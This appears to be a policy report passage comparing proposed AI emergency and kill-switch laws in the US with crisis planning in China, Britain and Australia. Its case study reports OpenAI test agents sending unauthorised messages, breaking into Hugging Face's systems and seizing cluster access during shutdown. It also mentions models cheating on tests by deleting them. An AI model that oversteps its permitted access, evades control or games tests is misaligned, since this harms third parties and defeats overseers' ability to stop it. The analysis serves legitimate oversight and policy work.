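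OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the June 27 alert, and the other dates come from OpenAI's own account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity; on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
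| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, makes some repairs and later resumes testing |
| July 10–12 | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and break into its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

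The agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI began stopping them. A legal power to order a shutdown would not have helped during that week, because nobody who could have used it knew what was happening. Part of the problem was that the company's leaders handling the July 5 investigation did not know about the messages their colleagues had seen in May.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

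Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill's text is dated July 13, so its drafters apparently wrote it before they could have known about OpenAI's role, which may explain why it fits the incident rather badly.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company has duties under it only if it does all of the following:

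- operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one
- offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. DHS, acting through the director of CISA, would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. Officials could therefore widen or narrow the law's reach without going back to Congress.

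DHS would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each covered company to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down entirely. The ability to suspend one group of users is especially valuable, and might have prevented the worldwide shutdown that followed June's export order.

DHS would have to consider requiring a graduated response framework, but could decide against it. The options include slowing a model down, disabling a single ability, and moving the services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, if a hospital uses the model to schedule operations, moving the hospital to an earlier version may be much safer than cutting off its access.

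Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term covers loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It also covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system. None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing".

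The emergency power belongs to the secretary of homeland security, who must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither can veto an order. The secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred, and the order must be proportionate to how serious and immediate the incident is. The bill does not require a written finding beforehand. The secretary must explain the determination in a report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

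A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. DHS then has to verify this, for instance through an inspection. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order.

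### Applying the bill to the July breach

OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year from its models, so the bill would probably cover the company. The bill is less certain to cover the internal model, because the definition refers to technology that a company offers to others, and OpenAI did not offer this model to anyone. Government lawyers could argue that once a company qualifies through its commercial products, its duties extend to every sufficiently expensive model it runs. Congress should settle this in the bill's text.

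The exemption for structured testing is a bigger problem. OpenAI could argue that the whole breach happened during a test. DHS could answer that an attack on a real company is outside any test, even if it began as one. DHS's reading is more sensible, but officials should not have to settle what "outside" means while agents are moving through a company's network. The exemption could end when a system affects anyone who has not agreed to take part in the test.

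The bill covers some of the early warning signs more clearly than it covers the attack, because the unauthorised messages and internet access began during training runs in May, and the exemption covers testing but does not mention training. If OpenAI had recognised what its team saw in late May as a loss of control, it would have had to report by about mid-June, nearly a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. If it had recognised the problem only from the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face, so the 15-day deadline is too long for an incident that is still going on.

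OpenAI had begun stopping the tests itself before the government could have issued an order. The order would still have required the company to preserve evidence and let DHS verify that the agents were no longer running. Verification by DHS might have reassured Hugging Face's customers more than a statement from OpenAI.

The bill would help less in the earlier example, where a cloud provider refuses to disconnect an escaped model. DHS could give orders only to covered companies, and a small hosting firm would not become one just because a thief rents its machines. A large cloud company might qualify because it sells access to frontier models, but it could argue that it isn't responsible for a customer's stolen copy. The bill therefore fills only part of the gap in existing emergency law. A short amendment letting DHS give orders to whoever controls the machines would fill much more.

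### A model whose weights are already public

If a developer has published a model's weights, an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could end the developer's own hosted service but would not affect copies that other people had downloaded. A company running a downloaded copy on its own computers would be outside the law unless it also sold access to the model and earned $500 million from it.

A strict rule might also make it unlawful for a covered company to publish weights, because the company could no longer shut down every copy. The bill tells DHS to consider how developers make weights available when it updates the definitions, so DHS could either exempt models with published weights or include them. That choice would affect the whole market for open models, so Congress ought to make it openly instead of leaving it to a rule that DHS has 90 days to write.

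Lieu has focused on models whose weights companies do not release. In a CNBC interview posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), he called for Congress to pass the bill in 2026 and said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already carrying out unauthorised hacks. A shutdown law can help control those models, but dangerous models with public weights require a power to block their release instead.

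### Bills that would block releases or limit growth

The other main bills give this power to the Commerce Department or a new agency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator within Commerce, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

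| Measure | Main power | When the government could use it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Halt a running system | After a covered incident | Introduced July 23; sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Suspend development, release or internal use | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 23; Trahan has since released a revision |
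| MONITOR Act | Block a release | When a developer seeks approval | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a release, halt a system or limit growth | Varies by power | Discussion draft released December 2 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stop advanced development | From the start, until a new agency has rules in place | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027 |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they turned the oversight part of their Great American AI Act draft into a bill in only seven weeks.

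The July version has the most carefully designed emergency power of these measures. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and last 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Each order would have to specify what the company must do to get it lifted.

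The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of several listed kinds of incident. The incident must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The list includes a model evading its developer's control and a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

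July's agents fit both descriptions, even though OpenAI used the model only internally. Showing a risk of harm on that scale would be harder. Officials could argue that the damage might spread, because many other organisations use the models and software that Hugging Face stores, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. They could probably have justified a provisional order on July 19 if someone had told them about the incident. A few days later, the case for a final order would have been weak, because the tests had stopped and the OpenAI model's weights were in quarantine.

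The July version would also have made this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer have used export controls for that purpose, as they apparently did in June.

Trahan's revision still lets the government block dangerous models but no longer overrides state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. In September, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had asked Senate leaders for such standards in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

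#### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under this kind of licensing, the developer has to make the case for a model of uncertain safety before it reaches the market, whereas an emergency power leaves the model available until officials make a case against it. Licensing therefore protects better against the publication of dangerous weights, but it would also delay many harmless models.

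The broader SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations instead. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies. It also warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. CAISI's present budget is probably too small for that.

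Evaluators based at OpenAI in May might have heard about the unauthorised messages and passed the information on, or they might have missed it, as the company's own leaders did. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could presumably have sued over the July incident. Liability cannot stop a breach in progress, but it gives a company a financial reason to take an alert like the one on June 27 more seriously.

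The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in limiting the growth of AI capabilities. It would let CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on how much they put into developing new models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues argue that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Apart from an outright ban, this is the only power in these bills designed for the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues described in 2024, in which a company hands its research to a model and refuses to slow down. By the time such a model did something that counted as an incident, a shutdown order might be too late.

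Enforcing a limit on growth in AI capability would be difficult. Officials would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and researchers have not agreed on one. Limits on computing power are easier to check but would not cover improvements that come from better methods.

Timing is the draft's main weakness as a response to emergencies. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in January 2027, most of its protections would start in mid-2028.

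#### Banning superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar say it would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had established rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

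The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well find that some models already on sale meet that definition, and the bill would then require the government to halt and destroy commercial systems that millions of people use, even if they had never caused an incident. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what most people fear but would be much harder for officials to test for.

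### How specific should a trigger be?

A vague trigger lets officials act on dangers nobody foresaw, but companies cannot tell when the government may intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act vaguely defines loss of control as an AI system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples involve critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, but the definition is not limited to them. A coding assistant that passes a test by deleting the test could qualify. OpenAI says current frontier models do cheat in this general way, mostly by taking simple shortcuts. If companies reported every case, DHS would struggle to pick out the serious ones.

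Supporters can point out that any order has to be proportionate, so DHS could not lawfully shut down a popular model for cheating on a programming task. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues more generally for flexibility. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Freedman says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" won't work because AI moves too fast. Freedman wants the government to rely on independent verifiers, as the July FRONTIER Act would. Under that bill, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. July's agents took less time than that, about two days, to go from finding passwords to controlling several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

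A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Politico reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic said these were sensible policies it had been advocating since June.

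Anthropic's leaked draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft's threshold numbers are close to those in the July FRONTIER Act, so the dispute is about more than the size of the threshold. An official who can act only when a catastrophe is imminent may have to wait until the evidence is clear, which could be too late in a fast-moving case.

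Congress could avoid much of this dilemma by using different triggers for different measures. A broad trigger is reasonable for an order to preserve records or answer questions, since a mistake would do the company little harm. Cutting off one group of users should require more evidence, and shutting down a whole model should require the most.

### Will the switch work?

Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch". The AI Kill Switch Act would require the switch but do little to make sure it is reliable. DHS would audit a shutdown after ordering one, but the bill does not require companies to practise shutdowns beforehand. The bill's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would be due 90 days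 after the deadline for the binding rule, so companies might have to build the mechanism before they knew what the government considered good practice.

The July breach is a specific reason to run shutdown drills. On July 19, the day OpenAI began stopping the tests, agents gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. OpenAI still managed to stop them, but if a model controls the system engineers use to send the shutdown command, the command may never arrive. A good drill would check whether the switch still works when engineers can't trust their usual tools.

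Rehearsing a full shutdown of a commercial model would disrupt the many businesses that depend on it. Companies could test in stages, first on an internal copy and then on a small share of customers who had agreed to take part. They should also test who can use the shutdown switch, because an attacker who could send a convincing fake order or reach it directly could take down a service used by hospitals and banks.

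Supporters believe that a dependable switch would help the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The article also gives the Trump administration's opposing view that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive in AI. But June's export order shows that companies can face abrupt shutdowns even without a kill switch law.

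### Who could misuse these powers?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a single cabinet member order a company to shut off its main product. The order would have no end date, and the company's first appeal would go to the same official. A president could use this power to punish a company that criticized him or her.

The July FRONTIER Act is safer in this respect. Its orders expire, and the commerce secretary would have to justify the restriction at an expedited hearing. The company could then go to federal court. Congress would receive every order. Even so, a judge should review a provisional order long before its 45 days are up.

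Licensing could be abused in a different way from a halting power. To halt a system, the government has to point to an incident or a danger, but every new model would need a licence, so officials could delay one company's approval while hurrying a friendlier competitor's. Outsiders would find it hard to prove favouritism. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would improve on the informal practice.

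Foreign governments are worried too, because their hospitals, companies and ministries use American models. In late July, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to notify users but does not mention allies. Requiring DHS to notify affected foreign governments, and to explain the danger where it could, might calm some of those fears.

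### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these measures had become law by early December. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed Lieu and Moran's bill as in committee in late August. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning a bill to make AI developers build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, cited an Associated Press survey in which members of both parties expected no AI legislation to move, even though the heads of leading AI companies were asking for regulation. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the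 House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The bills became more detailed that autumn. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act for comment on November 19, and Targeted News Service dates the full discussion draft to December 2. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, a Utah Republican, emphasised clear rules, outside checks and room for states to set their own safeguards. Of the three bills Transformer covers, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act, but he had not formally joined it.

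In remarks prepared for a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and called for immediate action, according to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*. He cited warnings of human extinction from AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A senator's declaration has no legal effect, but it may help Sanders build support for reintroducing the ban in 2027, when Democrats will control Congress. President Trump will still be able to veto anything they pass.

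Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, acting without new legislation, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors might catch a problem like the one OpenAI's team noticed in May, but they cannot order a company to stop a model.

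## Emergency plans outside the United States

Most companies that build frontier AI are American, which makes AI emergencies harder for other governments to handle. A British or Australian minister who wanted a dangerous model stopped might have to persuade a company in San Francisco or an official in Washington to act. China is the main exception, because it has its own frontier developers and its government can give them orders.

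### AI in China's national emergency plan

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, replacing the 2005 version. An article in the Australian publication The Strategist, *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), calls China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* says the plan classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

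China's national emergency plan, as printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025), mentions AI security once, in a list of things for officials to monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, food safety and unusual financial movements. A different part of the plan defines emergencies as natural disasters, accidents, public health events and threats to public security. It lists cyber incidents under accidents but does not mention AI. The version from Xinhua, the state news agency, *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, presents the published text as the plan's "main contents", so the full plan may contain more about AI.

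The omission matters because the plan assigns leaders by type of emergency. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates the response to cyber and data security incidents, and the National Health Commission handles health emergencies. If criminals used AI to attack a bank or make a pathogen, it would be fairly clear who was in charge. If an AI system escaped its developer, the Cyberspace Administration would probably lead the response, as the closest match, but the plan does not specify this. The United States has the same gap, but China can close it faster because the party leadership can set up a national command body for any very serious emergency and appoint somebody to run it.

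Two of the plan's general rules would suit an AI emergency well. Local officials must immediately report any event that might grow into a major emergency, even if it does not yet meet the threshold. They should also raise the response level decisively for events that are unlikely but very dangerous. A stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone would fit both rules. But separate plans for each kind of emergency set the exact conditions for starting a response, so officials would need either an AI plan or a cyber plan that they could apply to the case.

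### The guide for AI companies

The more detailed Chinese document is a guide for companies that offer generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted it in September 2025. It is guidance, not law. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises its four phases, which closely follow those in China's Emergency Response Law.

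| Phase | What the guide asks for |
|---|---|
| Preparedness | Plans for each type and level of incident, a response team, training, drills, secure systems and keyword libraries |
| Monitoring and early warning | A monitoring strategy, data analysis and automatic alerts |
| Response | Assessing the incident, starting the plan, investigating, fixing the problem, then restoring and testing the service |
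| Review and improvement | Regular evaluations, simulation exercises and a record of lessons learned |

The guide has ten categories of incident, taken from a 2023 national standard, and four levels of severity. Companies should report incidents at level 3 and above immediately and can report the rest routinely. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the level depends partly on the importance of the affected services and data and on the size of the business losses. These levels have the same weakness as the OECD's grades. A company that discovered a spy copying its model weights might have lost no business, so only the importance of the data could justify an urgent report.

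Many of the incidents the guide covers involve content. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* groups them into content, data and network attacks, and Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes the guide in its headline as a content control standard. The keyword libraries also focus on content, since companies use them to filter a model's output. The guide does include cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with a model by attackers. But because it is for companies that provide services, it may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

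*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* identifies two larger gaps. First, Chinese regulators require companies to test models before release for 31 risks, such as discrimination, unfair commercial practices and banned content, but not for whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could copy itself. Second, they do not require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to specific safeguards if their models reach specific dangerous abilities. However, TC260's draft standard of February 2024 told developers to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons.

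Chinese companies have done little to fill these gaps voluntarily. Three of them promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and none had done so by the time the paper appeared. American and European companies have also broken similar promises. In a survey of 13 Chinese developers by the consultancy Concordia AI, only three had published results from risk evaluations. A government that relies on developers to spot an emergency needs to know what they are testing for.

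### What China has practised

China's written rules for emergency exercises are stricter than most. Agencies that draft emergency plans must rehearse them regularly, and officials who fail to do so can be held responsible. The TC260 guide also recommends drills for companies. But these instructions are not evidence that anyone in China has rehearsed an AI emergency.

The best evidence of emergency response in practice is China's handling of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand users and delete emails or important business data. Regulators moved swiftly to restrict OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and shut down anything that looked risky.

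This was a fast response to a fairly small problem. It showed that Chinese regulators can issue warnings and control what state bodies install, but it did not test whether they could stop a system that was already spreading. Anyone can download open-source software, so a restriction on state bodies does not stop copies running elsewhere.

China may also find it hard to learn from its emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* recommends "blameless" reviews, because engineers are more honest about mistakes when nobody will punish them. Under the national plan, however, the findings of an official investigation are a basis for holding people responsible. The plan forbids officials to delay or conceal reports, but an engineer who expects to be blamed still has a strong reason to hide a problem for as long as possible.

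### Britain's missing powers

Britain has one of the world's best-funded AI testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but ministers have few legal powers designed for an AI crisis. A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, concluded that the government could not intervene as it would need to. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the report, told TIME that ministers might pull the levers they have and find them "not really attached to anything". The report also called the existing safeguards, which rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile", according to Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon.

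The report makes 34 proposals, most of them meant for the government's planned AI bill. The emergency powers would let ministers:

- demand information from AI companies
- direct what the companies do
- restrict access to a model during a crisis

Companies would also have to report serious incidents, and the leading ones would take part in regular tests of the country's readiness. CLTR models these proposals on Britain's approach to biological threats and wants a national AI security strategy to match the one for biosecurity.

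Shaffer Shane presents the plan as a substitute for the kind of rules the EU has adopted. The government would accept that companies will release more dangerous models than it would like, and prepare for the consequences. This is realistic for a country that wants American investment and cannot regulate American companies very tightly. The government would also give up the chance to prevent emergencies that no response can fix, such as the publication of dangerous model weights.

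The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations with the force of an act of Parliament if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that they have no powers. The act would cover an AI system that was shutting down hospitals, but it might not cover the theft of a model that had not yet harmed anyone. Officials would also have to write the regulations during the crisis, and governments have been very reluctant to use the act, and did not do so even for COVID-19. Shaffer Shane's complaint about relying on "20- or 50 year-old legislation" is as much about speed as about law, since action might be needed within hours.

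The bigger limit on the proposed powers is geography. If the escaped model from the cloud example were running in a British data centre, a minister could order the operator to disconnect it, provided the law covered data centres as well as AI companies. This power would be useful because Britain has more than 520 data centres, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. If the model were running in Virginia, the minister could order the developer to cut off its British users but could do nothing about the model itself. Even that order would work only if the developer could separate British users from everyone else, which Anthropic apparently could not do quickly in June 2026.

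### Why AI is not on Britain's list of emergencies

Britain decides what to prepare for using a National Security Risk Assessment, most of which is secret, and a public National Risk Register based on it. Both treat AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute risk, which could become an emergency on a particular day. This affects planning because officials prepare for acute risks by working through a specific bad scenario.

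Mengesha and colleagues attribute this partly to the rules of the assessment, which require an estimate of each risk's likelihood. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. Floods are easy to assess this way because there are centuries of records, but there are no records for loss of control of AI, and experts disagree enormously about how likely it is.

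Neither cut-off is a good reason to leave AI out now. Some forecasts of AI catastrophe are far above the likelihood floor. The two-year horizon made more sense when the dangerous abilities were hypothetical. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own, and two government departments wrote an open letter to business leaders about it. Three months later OpenAI's models broke into a real company. A similar attack on a British hospital or bank is an acute risk in the ordinary sense of the term, and officials could write a scenario for it today. Loss of control on a larger scale is harder to quantify, so the Chinese rule that officials should respond strongly to extreme events, even unlikely ones, is a better guide there than a cut-off.

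The British government has begun testing what it can do in an emergency as well as ranking what might happen. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a separate team tried to find faults in the results. Much of this should help in an AI emergency, since people who lose their water supply need the same help whatever the cause. But a general assessment is unlikely to test whether anyone can find and disconnect a rogue model unless officials add that to the list.

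Officials could start from *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government publication that describes five ways AI might develop. Mengesha and colleagues compared these scenarios with their own library of AI crises and judged that every crisis could happen in at least two of them. The scenarios mostly describe what the world might look like, so the remaining job is to work out what officials would have to do in each.

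### The AI bill that has not appeared

CLTR wrote its proposals for a bill that TIME was already calling long-delayed in September 2025. The government had not announced the bill's contents or when a consultation would start. A year later, a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but there was still none by early December 2026.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out different priorities on November 30. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and will use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that includes the disclosure of risks and incidents. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter reported in December that international principles are to come before a British bill. The Institute for Government, a think tank, responded the same month with *Five ways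 the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

The Cabinet committee could solve one of the problems that the RAND Europe exercises exposed, since a group led by the prime minister can decide quickly whether the country is in a crisis, but it cannot give ministers legal powers over companies. There is a decent argument for agreeing on principles with other countries before writing broad rules at home, because companies would otherwise face different rules in every country, but the argument is much weaker for emergency powers. Britain does not need other countries' agreement to create a power to demand information from a company during a crisis, or to disconnect a machine in a British data centre, and Parliament could do so in a short, separate bill.

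The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was at report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, would update the rules for companies that run essential services. As introduced, it would also bring large data centres under those rules and let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. If those parts survive, ministers could probably order a data centre to disconnect a model that threatened national security, but they would still have no clear power over the model's developer.

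### Should Australia have a separate AI category?

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents through its existing crisis arrangements. The plan says the government is preparing for "any potential AI-related incident" and is still working out how AI harms fit into the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework. That framework names a minister, a coordinating department and a national plan for each hazard it lists, but it does not list AI.

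Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, argue in The Strategist that Australia's crisis management framework should cover AI crises separately from cyber incidents. They expect officials would otherwise treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, with the cybersecurity minister leading the response and the Department of Home Affairs coordinating it. The framework defines a cyber incident as an event that affects the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects none of these. If a model escapes and copies itself, they write, the harm comes from what the model does and not from a compromised system.

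The weapons example is convincing. The other is less so, because an escaping model will usually break into something on the way. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's servers, and a thief who takes model weights has breached confidentiality. Cyber responders would have a lot to do in both cases, and a separate AI category could lead to a dispute over which team was responsible. A sensible compromise would be to add the category but let the cyber team respond to any break-in at once, with AI specialists joining as soon as someone suspects a model is involved.

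The rest of the proposal would be useful with or without a new category. Australia has a National Coordination Mechanism that brings the relevant people together in a crisis, but AI developers, data centre operators and safety researchers mostly have no connection with it. Grundy and Sadler want officials to meet these groups before a crisis and agree on what each could do, such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service or isolating a system. They also want the government to check that its critical infrastructure law covers the companies that supply computing power for advanced AI, and to add AI scenarios to the national exercise programme. They argue that Australia needs a plan partly because it depends on foreign models, so officials need to know in advance whom to call in the United States.

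Apart from its rules on incident reporting, the European Union puts more of the preparation on companies. Under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, a developer has to define levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached. It also has to estimate when they might pass the highest level. The authorities could use these estimates to plan a response. Most governments lack such forecasts from the people who know most about the next model, but the forecasts will be reliable only if the companies are frank.

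### How well prepared are 24 countries?

The broadest comparison so far is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), which rates 24 countries, including China, the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States, on 22 aspects of AI governance. Its ratings for incident response depend on public evidence of an emergency plan that covers AI, coordination between agencies, exercises, the handling of real incidents, reviews afterwards, and the restoring of systems or checking of corrections.

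They then put each country in one of five tiers. The top two, S and A, are for countries with "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how many countries reached those tiers on the aspects most relevant to emergencies.

| Aspect of governance | Countries in the top two tiers, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI risks | 16 |
| Coordination between agencies and dedicated regulators | More than half |
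| Incident response, including plans and exercises | About 10 |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises with other countries | 7 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 |

These numbers measure readiness less well than they appear to. To reach the top tier for incident response, a country needs a plan and must have either held an exercise or handled a real incident. A government could get the highest rating if it had a two-page procedure that mentions AI, required its agencies to consult each other, and had once dealt with a chatbot's leak of customer data and published a report afterwards. It would not need to have rehearsed anything or to have the power to disconnect a dangerous model.

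The researchers check whether a document exists and mentions AI, not whether it would work. A single reference in a general plan, like the one in China's, might count. They also rely on public information, so a country that keeps its exercises secret may look worse than one that has done less and publicised it. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that finding no evidence of such arrangements does not prove that a country has none.

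Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote the report, with a co-leader from the University of Cambridge and contributions from companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. The governments they rated included China's. The report publishes its criteria in full and gives no overall scores or rankings, which leaves less room for favouritism than a league table would. Others could apply the same criteria to check the results.

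The order of the rows is more reliable than any single number. Watching for AI risks requires a few analysts and a website, and two-thirds of the countries do it. Far fewer have reached the top tiers for work that requires companies, agencies or foreign governments to cooperate. The exercise requirement is also stricter for international work, where a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario to reach the top two tiers. Only seven have done so, which is probably the most useful figure in the comparison, though secrecy could mean that the true number is a little higher.

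### Building crisis networks in advance

Chatham House's March 2026 report, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues for building networks between countries before they need them. If it does take a crisis to produce global rules, officials will have to handle its first hours without a treaty, using whatever contacts and procedures they already have.

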